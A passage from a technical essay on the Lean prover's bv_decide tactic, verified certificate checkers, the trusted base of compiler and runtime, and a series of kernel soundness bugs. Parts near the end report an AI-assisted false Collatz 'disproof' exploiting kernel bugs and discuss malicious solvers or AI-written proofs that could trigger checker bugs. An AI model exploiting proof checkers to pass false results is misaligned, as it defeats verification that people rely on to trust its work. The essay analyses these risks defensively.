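The import is much slower than the fastest verified checker but only a little slower than another one, cake_lpr. On a 58.7-gigabyte certificate, Szeider's program used 3,110 seconds of processor time and cake_lpr used 2,560. The solver took almost five hours to produce that certificate, and checking it during the run made the whole process 18% longer.

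The largest finished theorem is that every red-blue colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 312 contains three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones, and that 312 is the smallest number for which this is true. The solver spent 4,045 hours of processor time on it and produced 25.9 terabytes of certificates, which took another 1,087 hours to import. Szeider also proved in Lean that the formula given to the solver correctly expresses the problem, so the final theorem is about the colourings themselves.

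Another of his theorems settles a discrepancy in the literature over how many essentially different ways there are to cover every square of a 16-by-16 chessboard with as few queens as possible. A standard online encyclopedia of number sequences gives 43. Rostami and Bright used a SAT solver in 2025 to correct this to 371, and the Lean theorem confirms their number.

Szeider tested the import by damaging its inputs. He swapped pieces of certificates, cut them short, changed single digits and stopped the solver midway. In all 13 tests, Lean rejected the result and produced no theorem.

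However, Szeider is not willing to claim a theorem from his largest run. It produced the 174 terabytes of certificates mentioned earlier, and its aim was to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. The computation had more than 300,000 parts, and every certificate passed. But each compiled check adds an assumption to Lean that the checker returned "true" on a certain stream of data. An early version of the program used the same name for the stream in every part, so the assumptions together implied that one stream refuted many different formulas. This is impossible, and contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything. Szeider has since given each import its own name, but correcting the hexagon result would require solving the whole problem again.

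### Amazon

The public record of what Amazon has proved with bv_decide is much thinner than the record for LLVM.

The most natural candidate for bv_decide is LNSym, a simulator in Lean for proving Arm machine code correct. Arm processors compute on 32-bit and 64-bit registers, so proofs about their code repeatedly need the kind of fact bv_decide handles, such as whether a sequence of shifts and additions gives the intended value. The tactic therefore suits LNSym, but this doesn't establish which theorems about Arm programs depend on bv_decide.

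There is even less evidence that bv_decide has been used on Amazon's AI chips. Bit-blasting suits circuits well, which is a reason to expect such work but does not show that Amazon has verified a chip this way.

Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, is evidence that Amazon relies on Lean, but it should not count as a use of bv_decide. Its developers use Lean to prove properties of the language, but Lean has many other tactics, and a proof about access rules need not involve machine integers.

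## De Moura's argument for untrusted solvers, and the bugs that tested it

bv_decide follows a pattern that Leonardo de Moura, the project's mentor, recommends for automated proof in general. His February 2026 essay, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, starts from the premise that solvers and AI systems are too complex to trust. Checking a finished proof is much simpler than finding one, so a kernel of a few thousand lines can do it, and people can audit a program of that size completely. Other programmers can also reimplement the kernel in other languages, and the versions can be checked against each other. De Moura concludes that engineers can use any solver or AI, however unreliable, as long as such a kernel checks its proofs.

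Four years earlier, in a discussion on Lean's public chat titled *Type theory of lean 4* (Cheval, 2022), he had named Z3, which he helped build, as one of the complex solvers that many verification tools trust even though the solvers have bugs. He wrote that auditing SMT solvers and then trusting them would be "a recipe for getting a bunch of proofs of False". `False` is Lean's name for a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

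The essay is about proof in general. De Moura discusses bv_decide itself in a Stanford lecture he gave four days earlier, *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean* (de Moura, 2026). He presents certificate checkers and Lean's kernel as two cases of one principle, that of separating a complex, untrusted search from a simple, trusted check. Because bv_decide's certificate checker is verified, he writes, bugs in CaDiCaL "can't produce false proofs".

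That narrower claim fits the design, but the same slides also list bv_decide among tools that have "No axioms, no trust-me flags" and whose proofs the kernel checks in full. This is wrong for bv_decide, because Lean adds an axiom whenever the tactic relies on a certificate. Böving and colleagues describe their tool more carefully, as "trusting only the Lean compiler and kernel". De Moura repeated the general claim in October, telling Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that users need to trust "only the kernel". That is true of most Lean proofs but not of those that use bv_decide's checker.

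### Push-button solvers

In his essay, de Moura also complains that push-button solvers return only pass or fail, which gives an AI nothing to learn from. He adds that proofs relying on heuristic solvers often break when the solver changes, or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. These complaints might seem to apply to bv_decide.

bv_decide is a push-button tool, but when a statement is false it usually returns an input for which it fails, and an AI can learn from that. Stored certificates protect a proof from solver updates, because `bv_check` never runs the solver. Rewording a theorem can invalidate its certificate, but the problem is still finite, so a solver with enough time can produce another. The heuristic solvers in de Moura's complaint often deal with "for all" statements, where they have to guess which instances matter. His lecture describes Z3 users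 who proudly report millions of instances for a problem that needed only a handful. For bitvectors and large case analyses he recommends bv_decide, and he compares such tactics to a calculator that lets an AI skip the arithmetic.

The complaint does apply to timeouts. A user whose multiplication problem times out gets no counterexample and little indication of what to change. A new version of Lean could also invalidate stored certificates if it changed the simplification rules.

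### The compiler enters the trusted base

Lean's kernel can evaluate a program by applying its definitions step by step, but this is too slow for bv_decide's checker. Until early 2026, the kernel instead called compiled code and accepted the answer under a general axiom named `ofReduceBool`. Since Lean 4.29.0, the tactic has run the compiled checker itself, a change Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up*. If the checker returns "true", the tactic adds an axiom stating that this particular computation equals true. In Breitner's example, the list of axioms behind a theorem now includes `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` instead of `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`.

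The kernel accepts an axiom without proof. It still checks that the theorem follows from the axiom, but if the compiled checker wrongly returned "true", the axiom would be false and anyone could derive a contradiction from it. The trusted base therefore includes Lean's compiler and its *runtime*, the low-level code that handles memory, strings and files while a Lean program runs.

In 2022, before bv_decide existed, de Moura sharply criticized this kind of proof. He wrote that he "deeply regret[ted]" adding the feature, because its intended user never used it and it caused a lot of confusion. He also warned that the compiler had many bugs that people could exploit to prove `False`. The kernel also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, but GMP has a clear specification, is heavily tested and could be replaced by other libraries, whereas Lean's only compiler was new and infeasible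 to verify. His "disaster scenario" was an important theorem that turned out to depend on a compiler or runtime bug.

De Moura wanted Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, to ban the feature, but he accepted it for software verification in which no participant is adversarial. Mario Carneiro, who develops the Lean checker lean4lean, would have let Mathlib keep it in a clearly marked folder. He thought worrying about compiler bugs was "on the paranoid end of the spectrum", and that users could trust some proofs less than others as long as everyone knew which ones.

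bv_decide fits de Moura's exception as long as people write the proofs, but his 2026 essay is about AI systems that write both the software and the proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. According to the same chapter, compiled evaluation inside an honest tactic such as bv_decide is "generally trustworthy", because the extra code it relies on is "fixed and vetted". His general argument is therefore weakest for bv_decide in the setting that worries him most.

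*External checkers*, separately written programs that recheck Lean proofs, do not close this gap. According to the Lean Language Reference, they could not check these proofs at all up to Lean 4.28.0, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The result is now an ordinary axiom, so they can check the rest of the proof, but they still do not rerun the computation, and a user has to decide whether to permit the axiom. The daily check of Mathlib with the external checker nanoda uses a list of permitted axioms. Hanson (2026) noted in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?* that this check would catch a proof by compiled evaluation.

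### Carneiro's objection

In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) suspected that bv_decide used compiled evaluation more than necessary. He argued that large certificates need it, but that the kernel could check small ones. He added that the small cases are worth optimising because many calls to Lean's arithmetic tactics prove facts as simple as x < x + 1 on whole numbers.

Böving replied that checking the certificate is only part of the work. The kernel would also have to repeat the bit-blasting, which depends on fast lookup tables that compiled code handles well and the kernel does not. The problems he had seen from researchers and companies produced circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes. Simplification usually solves anything smaller without adding an axiom. He guessed that checking in the kernel would help about 0.1% of users. Carneiro answered that bv_decide had no users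 in Mathlib or Batteries, another Lean library, so the percentage did not apply there.

The evidence favours Böving on large problems, since replaying a certificate step by step exhausted the memory in Szeider's test. Nobody in the discussion measured small problems. Böving conceded that some 8-bit problems might be small enough, but he thought splitting them into cases or writing a separate tool made more sense than changing bv_decide. Carneiro's objection therefore holds for a narrow class of theorems, and it is unknown how many people need them.

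He also complained that `ofReduceBool` looked the same in a list of axioms whether bv_decide or something else had used it. Lean lets programmers attach a faster replacement to a function, and the compiler uses the replacement while the kernel uses the original definition. Carneiro proved `False` by attaching a replacement that gave a different result from the original, and the list of axioms didn't show that he had done so. Böving answered that bv_decide uses only replacements from Lean's own library, which people can review.

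The axioms introduced in 2026 make honest uses easy to trace, because each axiom's name contains the tactic's name and clicking it leads to where the axiom was added. They give less protection against deliberate deception. When Carneiro suggested a separate axiom for bv_decide in 2025, Böving pointed out that anyone else could use it, and Carneiro agreed.

### Two bugs in the runtime

In April 2026 a programmer set a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. According to the programmer's post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, more than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find a memory error in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

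The cause was the same wraparound that makes x < x + 1 false on a computer. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If a program requested 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped to 23, and the program could then write past the end of the 23-byte block. bv_decide would have produced a counterexample to the claim that n + 24 is never less than n, but the runtime is written in C++ and nobody had stated that claim in Lean.

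bv_decide's checker uses byte arrays, so it depends on the faulty function. But the error needs a request for nearly 2^64 bytes, about a hundred thousand times the size of all the certificates from Szeider's largest run. An ordinary bv_decide proof would not trigger it.

The security company Trail of Bits found a bug closer to de Moura's disaster scenario. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. For an astronomically large starting position, its definition in Lean's logic gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Ilunga's team derived a contradiction from the two answers and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and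 corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

The false proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs whatever program the user chooses. bv_decide always runs the same checker, which should not need to cut a string at such a position, so the bug is unlikely to have affected any bv_decide theorem proved in good faith. The same kind of mismatch in an operation the checker does use could affect one, and `check_sound` would not protect against it, because that theorem is about the definitions and not the compiled code.

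`check_sound` covers every possible certificate, but a malicious solver could still produce one designed to trigger a runtime bug when the compiled checker reads it. Neither the lean-zip post nor Ilunga describes such an attack, but it matters because de Moura's argument is supposed to cover hostile solvers as well as faulty ones.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel also had bugs that summer. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, which already allowed easier attacks.

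Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a more serious case, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker written in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug.

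*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated errors. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain complex data types. Nanoda made that check but missed a different one, and the file exploited both gaps. Nanoda's developers had fixed their error a week before Gopinathan's report, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda bug report. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel within an hour.

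lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of its code. Separately written checkers are useful only to the extent that they really are separate.

An attacker could reach the kernel bug only with a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal checks. bv_decide does not need to do this, so ordinary proofs that use it were not at risk. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura rejected the idea because the kernel must refuse bad input from any source. In a comment that Openwall (2026) reproduced in a security notice, he said of such cases, "This is going to keep happening", and added that AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs.

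### Paulson's objection

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Lawrence Paulson, who created the prover Isabelle, questioned the value of external checkers. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a prover's kernel had missed. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it won't start.

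De Moura's postmortem of 1 August seems to give a direct answer. It reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found further mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught.

The postmortem lists six fixes for these mistakes. Judging by Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, three fixed known soundness bugs, meaning bugs that let the kernel accept a false theorem. One fixed a possible soundness bug, and the other two did not concern known soundness bugs. Two of the three known bugs did not affect people who used comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, which rechecks an exported copy outside the process that built it. The third could let comparator accept a false proof if it used only the official kernel, but not if it also used nanoda. This bug is a real counterexample to Paulson's pattern, though it was found through a deliberate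 search and not through a false theorem that someone had believed.

Paulson also objects to the size of the kernel, a problem that external checkers do not solve. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complex data types, and the Collatz bug was in one of them. Isabelle and the related provers HOL Light and HOL4 derive such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that this takes a lot of tedious work and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Still, his objection weakens de Moura's premise that the kernel is small enough to audit, since people had audited Lean's for years without finding these errors.

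### Verified kernels

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, some of which they proved correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes `lake check`, a new command in Lean 4.35.0 that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with the official kernel in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. This mode includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, whereas the normal version might return a wrong answer.

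Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked this theorem. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

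Breitner had first tried a checker that justified each step in set theory as it ran, but the extra work made it too slow. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean community used con-leche to help check it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to.

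Con-leche is a compiled Lean program, so it has the same weakness as bv_decide's checker. De Moura writes that any remaining errors are most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses this risk. Breitner used AI to produce the translation, then proved that it follows the same algorithm. A false proof would have to get past two different compilers and runtimes.

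For a bv_decide theorem, these kernels recheck the reasoning around the axiom, including the proof of `check_sound`. None of them checks that the certificate check returned "true", so `lake check --paranoid` gives no additional protection against a compiler bug at that step. The same remedy could work here, with a second version of the certificate checker in Rust and a proof that it matches the first, but de Moura's October post announces no such plan. In 2022 he suggested writing a much simpler compiler for such proofs, which would be feasible to verify. The October post still lists verifying parts of Lean's existing compiler as future work.
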